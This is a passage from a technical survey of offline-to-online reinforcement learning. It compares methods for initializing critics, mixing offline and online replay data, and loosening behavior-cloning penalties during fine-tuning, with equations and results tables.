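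The extra rollouts are a drawback on real equipment. Dong and colleagues used between 20 and 200 per task, and 10 to 30 percent of them failed. An operator who accepts only the best available policy during the warm-up would not want weaker ones to run alongside it.

*OGPO* (2026), which fine-tunes generative robot policies, also initializes all its critics randomly. It fills the buffer with rollouts from the pretrained policy, and it was most sample-efficient without any offline critic training.

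Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, instead construct the starting critic from an imitation policy. They assume that demonstrators choose actions as SAC's formula prescribes, with $\alpha$ as the entropy parameter. Taking the logarithm and subtracting its average over actions gives

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha\big(\log \pi(a|s) + \mathcal{H}[\pi(\cdot|s)]\big),$$

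where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy. They estimate $V(s)$ from the returns of a few initial rollouts, and the policy supplies the rest. This critic does distinguish between actions, since it gives higher values to the ones the policy chooses more often.

But an action's frequency is only a proxy for its quality, and the scale can be wrong. Dodeja and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, so an action half as likely as another is valued 0.69 lower, which is most of the possible range if returns lie between 0 and 1. On most simulated tasks, their full method raised success rates from 50–60 percent to 80–100 percent. Part of this gain comes from a second component, which chooses between the imitation policy's action and the new policy's.

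### Critic-Free Pretraining

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, leave the critic out of the main offline phase. They train a policy by imitation for a million updates, then create a critic and train both on the offline data for a short warm-up, usually 10,000 updates. Online learning follows, with offline and new data together in the buffer.

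Unlike in WSRL, the agent collects no new data during this "warm-up." The critic still learns from the offline dataset, but for about 10,000 updates instead of a million, so the experiments compare long critic pretraining with very short pretraining.

Li and colleagues added this procedure to four algorithms and tested them on 25 tasks from OGBench and three from Robomimic, two collections of simulated manipulation tasks, with five runs each. Averaging their success rates over the OGBench tasks gives the following percentages before and after fine-tuning:

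| Algorithm | Critic trained throughout the offline phase | Critic-Free Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| QC | 37 → 75 | 34 → 81 |
| FQL | 20 → 52 | 4 → 62 |
| QCFQL-nstep | 23 → 80 | 7 → 82 |
| QCFQL | 27 → 76 | 4 → 83 |

All four improve on average, but three start with far lower success rates. For these three, the conventional offline phase uses the critic to improve the policy beyond imitation, while Critic-Free Pretraining does not. The user gives up much of the initial performance for a better result later, which may be acceptable in simulation but not on a production line.

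QC gives the clearest test of the critic itself because it trains its policy by imitation in both versions and uses the critic only to pick the best of several proposed actions. The new critic raised QC's average by about six points, and roughly three quarters of this gain came from the puzzle tasks. In the other algorithms, the policy changes along with the critic, so their results combine the two effects.

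The "after" figures may be the best results during training rather than the final ones, because none is lower than its "before" figure and several are identical to it. For conventional FQL on the puzzle tasks, they average 54 percent, although Li and colleagues describe a final success rate below 40 percent.

On Robomimic, the two versions mostly performed about equally. On the task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, Critic-Free Pretraining improved one algorithm from 73 to 82 percent, but FQL fell from 23 to 12 percent.

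The warm-up ablations support the idea that long training on mediocre data makes the critic too pessimistic. Training without any warm-up could be unstable, but short and long warm-ups gave similar results as long as the critic also guided the policy. When the policy only imitated the data during warm-up, the critic's targets kept using the dataset's mediocre actions, and longer warm-ups lowered the critic's values and led to worse fine-tuning.

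Li and colleagues also show the mechanism in a 16-state toy problem, which they designed so that the offline data lead mostly to a bad outcome while the online policy is nearly optimal. The new critic's errors shrank faster than the old one's. Because the mismatch was deliberate, the result shows that an old critic can hinder learning, but not how often this happens.

### Adding a new critic beside the old one

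Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, keep the offline critic and train a second one next to it. The frozen policy first collects 25,000 steps. The new critic then trains for 50,000 updates on the offline data and the newly collected data, with the objective

$$L_{\text{off}}(\psi) + L_{\text{on}}\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{off}}(\psi)\big).$$

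Here $\psi$ stands for the critic's parameters, $\alpha$ is a step size, and $L_{\text{off}}$ and $L_{\text{on}}$ are the temporal-difference losses on old and new data. The second term measures the error on the new data after a trial update on the old data. The objective favors parameters for which learning from the old data also reduces the error on the new data.

During fine-tuning, the policy maximizes a weighted average of the two critics,

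$$(1-\kappa)\,Q^{\text{old}}(s,a) + \kappa\,Q^{\text{new}}(s,a),$$

and both critics continue to learn. In AntMaze, the weight $\kappa$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the policy relies on the old critic at first and mostly on the new one later.

Shin and colleagues compared scores after 300,000 online steps, including the initial 25,000. Adding the second critic raised the average from 84 to 104 on nine locomotion datasets, from 78 to 94 on six mazes and from 50 to 77 on four Adroit datasets. A randomly initialized second critic did worse because it disrupted the policy early. A second critic trained only on the frozen policy's data also did worse because it adapted poorly once the policy changed.

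The gradual handover mattered most in the two large mazes, where the final scores were 78 and 91 when $\kappa$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, compared with 59 and 75 with equal weights throughout. This is evidence for keeping the old critic for the early phase.

### When the offline critic is worth keeping

The findings look contradictory, but the experiments differ in several ways that affect how useful an old critic can be.

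| Experiment | Offline data | Offline data kept online? | Effect of the pretrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, AntMaze | Broad, mixed quality | No | Faster learning |
| Zhou and colleagues, Kitchen and Adroit | Narrower | No | Smaller benefit or none |
| Dong and colleagues | 10 to 100 demonstrations per task | Yes, half of each batch | Little benefit, sometimes harm |
| Li and colleagues, OGBench | 1 to 100 million transitions | Yes | Neutral or harmful on average |
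| Li and colleagues, Robomimic | 300 successful demonstrations per task | Yes | Mostly neutral |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the benefit in AntMaze to coverage. The AntMaze dataset contains many routes through the maze, so the critic can learn which directions lead toward the goal. Dong and colleagues used a few successful demonstrations, which give the critic much less to compare. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because a new critic helped more on OGBench than on Robomimic, even though the OGBench datasets are much larger. Li and colleagues attribute this to the many poor trajectories in such data, whose low returns pull down the critic's values.

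Keeping the offline data probably matters too. WSRL keeps only the pretrained networks, so discarding the critic loses information from the dataset that the agent can't get back. Dong et al. and Li et al. keep the dataset in the buffer, so a new critic can quickly relearn much of that information.

The algorithms also differ in how much damage an untrained critic can do. In WSRL, the critic can change the policy freely. In Dong and colleagues' main algorithm, it can only choose among actions sampled from the imitation policy and slightly corrected versions of those actions. Most of Li and colleagues' algorithms keep an imitation term in the policy's objective. An untrained critic is less dangerous under these limits than in Shin and colleagues' locomotion experiments, where the policy had no such limits and random initialization did worse.

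On this reading, the case for keeping the old critic is strongest when that critic was trained on broad data, the agent can't keep those data, and nothing else restrains the policy. To confirm this, a study would need to start from one policy and test both the old critic and a new one, each with and without the offline data. None of these studies reports all four combinations.

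## Mixing offline and online data in replay

An agent that keeps its offline data during fine-tuning needs a rule for how much of each training batch to draw from that data and how much from its own online experience. If the offline dataset holds 1,000,000 transitions, the agent has collected 5,000 online, and each batch contains 256, sampling uniformly from the combined data gives about 1.3 online transitions per batch on average, while drawing half the batch from each source gives 128.

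| Rule | Online transitions per batch | Uses of each online transition in 1,000 updates | Uses of each offline transition in 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half from each source | 128 | 26 | 0.13 |
| Online data only | 256 | 51 | 0 |

Under uniform sampling, nearly four in five online transitions go unused during those 1,000 updates, so the agent can keep repeating a mistake that its own data already show. With online data only, the critic trains on each new transition about 51 times, which is often enough to memorize chance details of a few episodes, and nothing keeps its estimates on the old data from drifting.

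The mixing rule also affects where the critic's errors end up, because a source that dominates the batch gets a close fit at the other's expense. *ROAD* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes each critic update as a projection. The network settles on the function it can represent that comes closest to the targets, with each transition weighted by how often it appears in the batches. Suppose the network can't distinguish two gripper positions, one from the old data with a target of 0.2 and one from the new data with a target of 0.8, and each is equally common in its own source. The squared error is smallest at the weighted average of the two targets, which is 0.203 under uniform sampling, 0.5 with half from each source, and 0.8 with online data only.

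### One buffer or two

The simplest scheme puts the old and new transitions into one shared buffer and samples uniformly. The share of new data in each batch then depends on the size of the offline dataset and grows as the agent collects more. With 1,000,000 offline transitions, new data remain the minority until the agent has taken a million online steps. The Kitchen dataset with complete demonstrations has only 3,680 transitions, so a batch of 256 contains about 148 new ones after 5,000 online steps, and only about three old ones after 300,000.

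Lee and colleagues saw the first problem when they fine-tuned a CQL agent trained on medium-quality half-cheetah data. Fine-tuning with a shared buffer was stable at first but slow, and it ended at a lower level. With online data only, average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000.

Keeping offline and online data in separate buffers lets the program fix the proportion of each in a training batch. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compares sampling equally from two buffers with sampling from a single shared buffer, using both very small and very large offline datasets. The small dataset was the Adroit data reduced to 22 expert demonstrations. On the pen task, the agent explored better with equal sampling because more of each batch consisted of rewarded transitions. On the door task, it explored just as well with the shared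 buffer, but the results varied more, which Ball and colleagues attribute to heavier reliance on the erratic data the agent was producing. With a large amount of medium-quality locomotion data, the shared buffer gave the agent an early advantage over learning without offline data, but the agent then struggled to improve further.

The exact proportion made less difference in their tests. Using 25 percent offline data slightly improved final performance on one walker dataset, but slowed learning and increased variation between runs on sparse-reward tasks. They chose 50 percent as the best compromise.

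### Balanced replay

A fixed proportion still treats all old transitions alike, even though some resemble what the agent is doing now and others come from behavior it has long left behind. Balanced replay, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2021 together with their ensemble of CQL agents, draws the similar ones more often. It measures similarity with the density ratio

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\text{on}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s,a)},$$

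where $d^{\text{on}}$ and $d^{\text{off}}$ say how common a state-action pair is in the online and offline buffers. If some pair makes up 8 percent of the online data and 2 percent of the offline data, its ratio is 4.

Estimating the two densities separately is difficult, so a small network learns the ratio directly from samples. Lee and colleagues derive its objective from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Apart from a constant, it works out to maximizing

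$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{online}}\left[\log\frac{w(s,a)}{1+w(s,a)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{offline}}\left[\log\frac{1}{1+w(s,a)}\right].$$

This is the objective of an ordinary classifier that predicts which buffer a pair came from. With equal numbers of pairs from each buffer, the probability that a pair came from the online buffer is $w/(1+w)$, which is 0.8 when $w = 4$.

The program samples each transition in proportion to a priority,

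$$\text{priority}(s,a) = \frac{w(s,a)^{1/T}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{offline}}\big[w(s,a)^{1/T}\big]},$$

with $T = 5$ for locomotion and 2.5 for robot manipulation. A high $T$ flattens the differences. At $T = 5$, the program draws a transition with a ratio of 32 only twice as often as one with a ratio of 1, so a mistaken ratio does limited damage.

New transitions enter with a much higher priority. For an offline dataset of $M$ transitions, Lee and colleagues give each of the first 1,000 online transitions the priority

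$$P_0 = \frac{M}{1000}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where $\rho$, either 0.5 or 0.75, is the combined probability of drawing one of them. With a million offline transitions at a priority of 1 and $\rho = 0.5$, each new transition starts at 1,000. Once the program has used a transition, its priority changes to the one given by the density ratio. Later arrivals start at the highest priority seen so far.

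In the locomotion tests, which ran for 250,000 online steps with four runs per dataset, balanced replay learned faster and more steadily than either a shared buffer or online data alone. All three versions used the ensemble, so the difference comes from the sampling. The gain was largest on the hopper and walker. Lee and colleagues also tracked the share of offline transitions in the batches. This share fell quickly when a random policy had collected the dataset, but expert transitions stayed in use throughout. In three manipulation tasks with camera images, half of the offline data came from random actions, and the sampler gradually stopped drawing that half even though it was not labeled as random.

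Later comparisons are less favorable to balanced replay. Yang and colleagues tested it with IQL on 24 tasks, where it averaged 61.8, about the same as the 62.2 they got by always using 10 percent offline data. Song, Lee and Park (2025), in *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, also found that it performed roughly as well as equal sampling across three fine-tuning algorithms. These results show that balanced replay does not generally improve on a fixed proportion, but they do not overturn the original result, because neither comparison used the ensemble of CQL agents that the method was designed for.

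### RLPD: old data without pretraining

Ball and colleagues asked whether the offline phase was needed at all. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data (RLPD), starts from a randomly initialized policy and uses the dataset only as training material during online learning. It has no pessimistic penalty and no imitation term. The algorithm, a modified SAC, works as follows:

1. Initialize a policy and ten critics at random. Put the dataset in one buffer and leave a second buffer empty for new transitions.
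2. After each environment step, draw several batches, each with half its transitions from each buffer.
3. Train all the critics on every batch. The target uses either one randomly chosen critic or the lower estimate of two.
4. Update the policy once to increase the average of all ten estimates.

Without further protection, equal sampling can make the critics diverge on hard tasks, because they still extrapolate to actions that neither buffer contains. RLPD counters this with layer normalization, which rescales the outputs of a hidden layer to a fixed overall size. If $\psi(s,a)$ is the normalized layer and $w$ the weights of the final layer, then

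$$|Q(s,a)| = \big|w^{\top}\text{relu}(\psi(s,a))\big| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\| \le \|w\|.$$

The relu function sets negative values to zero, and the formula omits a constant that depends on the layer's width. The bound holds for every action, including those missing from the data. Ball and colleagues illustrate it by fitting a network to points inside a small circle. An ordinary network's predictions keep growing outside the circle, while a normalized network's predictions level off.

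Unlike CQL's penalty, this bound doesn't discourage the agent from trying new actions. It also doesn't prevent moderate overestimates, so RLPD relies on the agent trying the overrated actions and learning their real value.

Layer normalization mattered most with little data. When Ball and colleagues trained on only the 22 Adroit demonstrations, RLPD still did better than earlier methods had with the full dataset, but without normalization it made no progress on any of the three tasks. The many updates per step spread rewards in the old data quickly to earlier states, while the ensemble keeps the critics from overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and takes less computation, worked on the walker but failed on tasks with sparse rewards. Some settings still depended on the task. In the large AntMaze, taking the lower of two estimates hurt performance,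 and using a single critic in the target restored it.

Across 21 AntMaze, Adroit and locomotion tasks with ten runs each, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier method in each family. On the Adroit door task, it scored 2.5 times the best previous result. It also solved all six AntMaze tasks in 300,000 steps, less than a third of the steps earlier methods used.

These results measure how quickly RLPD learns to perform well, but it performs poorly until then. The pretrained methods in the comparison start at a high level, while RLPD starts with an untrained policy and needs roughly 10,000 online steps to catch up. For a robot that takes ten commands a second, that is about 17 minutes of largely failed attempts. It can take longer on real equipment. *SERL* (2024), the robot-learning software that failed every trial in the peg comparison, uses RLPD as its core algorithm. The usual measure of the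 performance dip doesn't apply to RLPD because it has no pretrained policy whose performance could drop, but anyone who replaced a working policy with RLPD would initially lose all of that policy's performance. Layer normalization and the ensemble limit the critic's errors but not the robot's actions, so they don't protect against forbidden actions.

### What Hybrid Q-learning guarantees

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, had given a theoretical reason for keeping both sources in the batch. Their algorithm, Hybrid Q-learning (Hy-Q), also starts without pretraining, pessimism or any special exploration. In each round, it runs the policy that takes the critic's highest-rated action and adds the new transitions to its data. It then refits the critic to the offline dataset and all the online data together, working backward from the last step of the episode to the first.

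The argument splits the shortfall of $\pi^t$, the policy of round $t$, relative to any policy $\pi^e$ that one would like to match into two parts, one from values that are too low and one from values that are too high. Nakamoto and colleagues later used the same split for Cal-QL. If the critic undervalues the actions of $\pi^e$, the agent may never try them, so it depends on the offline data to value them correctly. If the critic overvalues $\pi^t$, the agent runs that policy, so the new data expose the error and the next refit reduces it. In each round, therefore, either the critic is accurate along the path of $\pi^t$ and $\pi^t$ is nearly as good as $\pi^e$, or the agent collects transitions that correct the critic.

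To keep the critic from undervaluing $\pi^e$, the dataset has to cover that policy. Song and colleagues measure this coverage with a transfer coefficient $C_{\pi^e}$, which is the largest ratio, among all the critics under consideration, of average error along $\pi^e$'s path to root-mean-square error on the offline data. Suppose a task has a single decision and $\pi^e$ always takes the same action. If that action makes up 4 percent of the dataset and a critic undervalues it by 1 but is right about everything else, the error along $\pi^e$'s path is 1, the error on the dataset is $\sqrt{0.04}$, or 0.2, and the coefficient is 5. If the action made up 25 percent of the data, the coefficient would be 2. If it never appeared, a critic could fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about it, so the coefficient would be infinite.

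Coverage is thus a much weaker demand than good average quality. A dataset of mostly poor attempts can still cover an excellent policy if it contains enough of that policy's actions in the right states. It doesn't need to cover every other policy, because the agent can check the rest for itself. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^{\pi^e} - V^{\pi^t}\big) = \tilde{O}\left(\max\{C_{\pi^e},1\}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{dH^2T\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}\right).$$

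$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and $T$ is the number of rounds. As in the Cal-QL bound, $d$ is the bilinear rank, $H$ is the episode length, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of candidate critics. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average shortfall per round.

Online data can show which actions are best in states the offline dataset doesn't cover. For example, an agent in state A can go left to B, where every action earns 1, or right to C, where one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The dataset covers only A and B, so a critic that rates the left action in C at 1 fits it as well as one that rates the right action at 1. Both critics value the two choices in A equally, because each predicts that the agent will earn 1 in C. An offline learner may therefore send the agent to C with the wrong critic, and the agent will earn nothing there. With online access, a few visits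 to C reveal which action earns 1.

The theorem assumes that the offline dataset has at least as many transitions for each time step as there are online rounds, so the old data keeps a substantial weight in every refit. If the offline share shrank toward zero, the critic could lose its accuracy on the actions of $\pi^e$, a form of forgetting. In practice, Song and colleagues draw a fixed, significant number of offline transitions in every update. The theorem's condition is sufficient but apparently not always necessary, since warm-start RL discards the dataset and can still learn quickly.

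Coverage is harder to check, because computing $C_{\pi^e}$ requires already knowing the good policy. Like the theorem for Cal-QL, this one also makes strong assumptions about the candidate critics and bounds only the sum over all rounds, so Hy-Q's first policies can be arbitrarily bad.

Song and colleagues tested a neural-network version of Hy-Q on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare and hard to reach. They used three offline datasets of 100,000 transitions each, one entirely from an expert and the others with 20 or 50 percent random play. Hy-Q learned nearly ten times faster than an online method designed for exploration in this game. CQL failed on all three datasets. Plain imitation failed on the half-random dataset, which fits the theory because that dataset still covers the expert's actions but is a poor model to copy.

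### The long-run cost of old data

Offline data may help at the start of fine-tuning but hinder it later. Zhou and colleagues found that Cal-QL loses performance early in fine-tuning as the offline share of its batches shrinks. After this early phase, however, Cal-QL with retained data learned substantially more slowly than RLPD in three environments, even though Cal-QL began with a pretrained policy and RLPD with a random one. They conclude that continued training on offline data hurts final performance and efficiency.

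That comparison can't establish the cause, because RLPD also fills half of every batch with offline data. The two methods differ in their pessimism, number of updates and starting networks. The experiment does show that continuing to train on old data with a pessimistic algorithm can be slow enough to cancel the advantage of pretraining. Zhou and colleagues also object on practical grounds that, whatever the final scores, datasets are growing and repeatedly training on all of a large one takes a lot of computation.

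A better test varies only the share of old data. Yang and colleagues did this with IQL on 24 tasks, with four runs each. The table averages their normalized scores within each family.

| Family | No offline data | 10 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 72 | 71 | 63 |
| Half-cheetah (5) | 61 | 72 | 70 |
| Walker (5) | 54 | 54 | 40 |
| Hopper (5) | 55 | 61 | 59 |
| Kitchen (3) | 5 | 45 | 43 |
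| All 24 | 54 | 62 | 56 |

The clearest result is in Kitchen, where IQL scored close to zero without offline data and a small share of it prevented this. The evidence that 50 percent is too much is weaker. The whole drop in AntMaze comes from one small maze, where the score was 70 with 10 percent offline data, 8 with 20 percent and 47 with 40 percent. This looks more like instability than a steady effect of the share. Scores in the other five mazes were slightly higher with 50 percent. On the walker, the drop came from the medium, medium-expert and expert datasets, again with large differences between runs.

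Experiments with IQL may also overstate the long-run harm from old data. IQL trains its policy by weighted imitation of the actions in the batch, so a larger share of old data means more imitation of old actions. RLPD has no imitation term, which could explain why Ball and colleagues found the proportion less important. If so, much of the harm comes from how the algorithm uses the old data, and an engineer might reduce it by removing the pessimism or imitation before discarding the dataset.

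The makeup of the dataset can also have lasting effects. After a million steps on the half-cheetah, Lee and colleagues' method reached a return of about 15,000 when it started from random data but only 12,000 when it started from medium-quality data. They suspect that random data expose the critic to more varied actions, which helps exploration later. Pessimism isn't the likely cause, since agents that started without it did no better.

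### Mixtures that adapt during training

If old data are most useful early on, an obvious remedy is to reduce their share on a schedule. Yang and colleagues tried lowering it steadily from 50 to 10 percent, and the average score was 59, below the 62 for a constant 10 percent. Their own method, ROAD, chooses the share as training proceeds. It treats five shares, from 10 to 50 percent offline data, as the options of a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks among options and favors those that have paid off. The payoff of a share is

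$$R = \Delta_{\text{off}} - \kappa\,\Delta_{\text{on}}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{off}}$ is how much higher the critic values the current policy's actions than the recorded actions, averaged over states in the offline dataset. $\Delta_{\text{on}}$ is the same average over states from the online buffer. $\kappa$ is normally 1. The first term represents progress beyond the old data. The second penalizes overestimation, because early in fine-tuning a critic that rates the policy's actions far above the agent's recent actions is probably too optimistic.

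Suppose training with 10 percent offline data gives $\Delta_{\text{off}} = 0.30$ and $\Delta_{\text{on}} = 0.25$, and training with 40 percent gives 0.25 and 0.10. The payoffs are 0.05 and 0.15, so the bandit prefers 40 percent. It also adds a bonus for shares it has rarely tried,

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\log(\min(k,\tau))}{N}},$$

where $k$ is the current period, $N$ counts the recent uses of that share, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. On most tasks only the last $\tau = 1{,}000$ periods count, which lets the preference change as the policy does.

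ROAD averaged 72 on the 24 tasks. Choosing the best fixed share for each task in hindsight would have given about 66, so ROAD's advantage can't come just from finding the right constant. Picking shares at random gave 58, which suggests that the payoff rule matters. ROAD beat the best fixed share on 23 of the 24 tasks, but 12 of those wins were by less than two points. The hopper tasks accounted for nearly half of ROAD's lead over a constant 10 percent share. On one hopper dataset, leaving out the overestimation penalty cut the score from 99 to 53.

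A weakness of ROAD is that its payoff judges the critic's training by the critic's own value estimates, without any actual returns. $\Delta_{\text{off}}$ is also the same difference that CQL's penalty reduces to prevent overestimation. ROAD assumes that the dataset is large enough to make these values reliable at the states it contains. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may become unreliable with sparse or narrow datasets. A wrong ranking at the start is also most likely with these datasets.

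Song, Lee and Park reweight individual trajectories instead. Their Adaptive Replay Buffer puts everything into one buffer and draws a transition more often if the current policy would probably have chosen the actions in its trajectory. Leaving out some clipping and a constant, the weight of every transition in a trajectory $\tau$ of length $|\tau|$ is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\lambda\,|\tau|}\sum_{t}\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\right).$$

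If the average log-probability is −1 in one trajectory and −3 in another, the program draws from the first about 55 times as often at $\lambda = 0.5$ and only 1.5 times as often at $\lambda = 5$. It recomputes the weights every 1,000 steps. Unlike balanced replay, this needs no extra network, but it ignores whether the agent still visits the trajectory's states. Averaging over whole trajectories keeps a few chance matches from dominating the batches. Clipping does too, and raising its upper limit too far lowered the score on one maze from 82 to 30.

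Song, Lee and Park tested the buffer with Cal-QL, PEX and FamO2O, a method that trains a family of policies with different degrees of caution. Averaged over the three, the scores after a million online steps were:

| Data | Shared buffer | Half from each source | Balanced replay | Adaptive Replay Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random | 19 | 23 | 21 | 32 |
| Locomotion, medium-replay | 75 | 75 | 77 | 87 |
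| Locomotion, medium | 70 | 82 | 80 | 87 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | 98 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| AntMaze | 79 | 85 | 82 | 88 |

The gains are largest where the offline data are poor, and in those runs the share of online data in the batches rose sharply. With expert data, the choice of buffer hardly mattered. Song, Lee and Park also say their method reduces the early loss of performance, but scores after a million steps don't measure early performance.

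Yang and colleagues object that any rule favoring old transitions close to the current policy turns the dataset into little more than extra online data. In a maze, such a rule would neglect recorded routes that the agent doesn't yet use, including better ones. ROAD avoids this by sampling uniformly within the offline dataset, but this means it can't distinguish good trajectories from useless ones. Yang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include the Adaptive Replay Buffer, so it doesn't show which limitation hurts performance more.

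Another approach generates new training data instead of reweighting existing data. Song, Lee and Park cite energy-guided diffusion sampling, a 2024 method that uses a generative model to create transitions resembling those the agent encounters online. These transitions could supplement real online data while it is scarce, but the model predicts their rewards and next states, so they can't correct the critic the way a real failed attempt does.

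## Loosening the pull toward past behavior

How strongly the policy imitates the actions in a batch is separate from the batch's mix of old and new data. In TD3+BC and similar methods, a weight balances imitation against choosing actions with high critic values. Fine-tuning has to shift that balance toward the critic, and the methods differ mainly in what controls the shift.

### What the weight controls

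Suppose an action is a single number, the recorded action in some state is 0, and the critic's estimate is $-(a-1)^2$, which is highest at $a = 1$. With weight $w$ on the value, the policy maximizes

$$-w(a-1)^2 - a^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a = \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

The policy chooses actions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for $w$ = 0.25, 1 and 4. If the critic is right, every increase in $w$ improves the policy. But if the true value is $-(a-0.3)^2$, the critic correctly rates a small positive action higher than an action of 0 but is wrong about how large the action should be.

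| Weight on value | Chosen action | Critic's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure imitation) | 0 | −1 | −0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.25 |

The estimate improves in every row, but the true value improves at first and then gets worse. Above a weight of 1.5, the policy does worse than pure imitation, and detecting this would require measuring real returns.

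Beeson and Montana ran a similar test offline in *Improving TD3-BC*. After training TD3+BC as usual, they froze the critic and trained the policy for another 250,000 steps with the cloning penalty cut to a fifth. The hopper score rose from 57 to 100 on medium-quality data but fell from 102 to 69 on a mix of medium and expert episodes. They suspect that the critic trained on the mixed data could not generalize beyond the actions it was trained on.

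The order of training mattered too. A policy trained with the weak penalty from the start on the medium-quality hopper data scored only 15. A weak penalty can therefore ruin a new critic but still work well with one that has already stabilized.

### Constraints built into imitation

AWAC has no separate penalty to loosen. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) designed it after testing BEAR, an offline method that fits a model of the behavior policy and keeps the learned policy close to that model. On the half-cheetah task, BEAR improved slowly online. With a looser constraint, its performance dipped at the start, much like SAC's. The behavior model also fitted the data less well as new transitions arrived, which may explain the slow improvement.

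AWAC starts from a similar constrained problem. It maximizes the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. At the same time, it limits the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the policy and all the behavior recorded so far. The exact solution is

$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_\beta(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

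where $\pi_\beta$ is the recorded behavior and a smaller $\lambda$ means a looser constraint. The program doesn't need a model of $\pi_\beta$. It draws actions from the replay buffer and trains the policy to imitate each one with weight $\exp(A/\lambda)$.

If two actions are equally common in the buffer and have advantages of 0.3 and −0.3, the policy should choose the better one 88 percent of the time at $\lambda = 0.3$ and 65 percent at $\lambda = 1$. An action that isn't in the buffer gets no weight, however high the critic's estimate of its value. This makes AWAC fairly stable, because the policy isn't trained toward untried actions whose values the critic overestimates.

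It also makes AWAC slow. Suppose the agent discovers an action with an advantage of 0.6, which makes up 1 percent of the recorded actions in a state, while the rest have an advantage of 0. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the weighting raises the new action's share to only 7 percent. Its share grows as the agent repeats it and the buffer fills with better behavior, so the constraint loosens gradually by itself.

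IQL, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced, also keeps untried actions out of the critic's targets. It trains a second network, $V(s)$, to estimate the value of the better recorded actions in each state, using the loss

$$L_\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is an ordinary squared error and $V$ is the average value. With a higher $\tau$, the loss penalizes $V$ more for being too low than for being too high, and the resulting $V$ is called an expectile. If half the recorded actions are worth 0 and half are worth 1, the expectile equals $\tau$, so $\tau = 0.9$ gives 0.9. If only one action in ten is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the same $\tau$ gives 0.5, compared with an average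 of 0.1.

The critic's target is then $r + \gamma V(s')$. Averaging over next states keeps IQL from overvaluing an action because of a lucky transition. The policy imitates recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp(\beta(Q-V))$, so a small $\beta$ gives nearly plain imitation. The critic's targets never use the policy, so a bad policy update can affect the critic only through the data the agent collects next.

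Kostrikov and colleagues fine-tuned IQL and AWAC for a million steps. Across six mazes, IQL's average score rose from 62 to 79, while AWAC's stayed at 18. AWAC started near zero in the four larger mazes and stayed there. They attribute this to its weak offline start, so the maze result may reflect poor pretraining more than slow fine-tuning. On three hand-manipulation tasks, IQL rose from 13 to 41 and AWAC from 16 to 34.

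*PROTO* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that AWAC and IQL usually ended only slightly above the best offline-trained policies, or below them. It points out that IQL never fully loses its caution, because its policy would pick the best action only if $\beta$ were infinite. In their comparison, Wang and colleagues likewise found both methods mostly stable but slow. IQL collapsed in Kitchen without offline data, which showed that this stability depends on having good data to imitate.

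### Lowering the penalty over time

The simplest schedule for an explicit penalty depends only on elapsed time. Beeson and Montana first run the pretrained policy for 5,000 steps to fill a new replay buffer. Over the next 245,000 steps, they multiply the penalty weight $\alpha$ at every step by

$$\kappa = \exp\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{\alpha_{\text{end}}}{\alpha_{\text{start}}}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of steps. The weight falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and is about 0.28 halfway through. It corresponds to $1/w$ in the earlier example, where halving it in this way would move the chosen action from 0.71 to 0.83.

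With the new buffer, the penalty makes the policy imitate its own recent actions, with exploration noise added. The penalty therefore slows changes to the policy without tying it to the original dataset.

Across 12 locomotion datasets, the average score rose from 83 to 100. Scores on the expert half-cheetah and hopper data, which left little room for improvement, hardly changed. *Improving TD3-BC* describes most learning curves as fairly stable, but one hopper agent took nearly the whole run to settle. Beeson and Montana acknowledge that the remaining drops in performance could be unacceptable in high-risk settings. They tested only tasks with dense rewards. Without a comparison to a constant penalty online, it's unclear how much the decay itself helped.

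A timed schedule also can't react to trouble. If performance collapses after 50,000 steps, the penalty keeps shrinking at the same rate.

### Letting returns set the penalty

Zhao, Boney and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the penalty weight after every episode according to the agent's performance:

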